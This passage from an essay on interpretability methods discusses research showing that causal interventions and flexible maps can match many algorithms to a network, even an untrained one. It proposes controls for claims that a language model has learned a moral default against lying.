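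Interventions are better evidence, but they don't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that could each do the whole task alone, and each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. They also started with two different algorithms and looked for each one in the network. Both fitted perfectly in many different places, under every intervention.

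The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they learn a huge range of tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ drastically from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

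Their count also leaves out interpretations that differ only in swapping 0 and 1, which they treat as mere relabeling. This is sensible for most purposes, but the same swap turned K into U and a default into something that needs an enabler. Even a method that found a unique algorithm by this standard could therefore leave the question about defaults open.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To claim that a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained language models, with random weights, on identifying who receives something in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a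 drink to". With a flexible enough map, the models matched an algorithm for this task in 100 percent of interventions. Researchers using such a map could therefore find a default against lying even in an untrained network.

The problem doesn't arise if researchers allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which treat each step of the algorithm as a set of directions in the hidden state. But they may then miss information that the network stores in some other way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small networks sometimes store information non-linearly, but that no pretrained large language model was known to store a variable with a causal role that way. Restricting the maps to linear ones is therefore reasonable for now.

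Someone who claims to have found a moral default should choose the map using familiar exceptions, such as poker, and then test it on exceptions that were not used to choose it. They should also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. Sutter and colleagues found that perfect matches required simpler maps as training progressed, so a default that the network learned should be easier to find after training than before. It would also be useful to compare two networks trained on opposite versions of the dorving texts. If a simple map finds "wrong unless defeated" equally well in both, the structure comes from the map and not from anything the networks learned about dorving.
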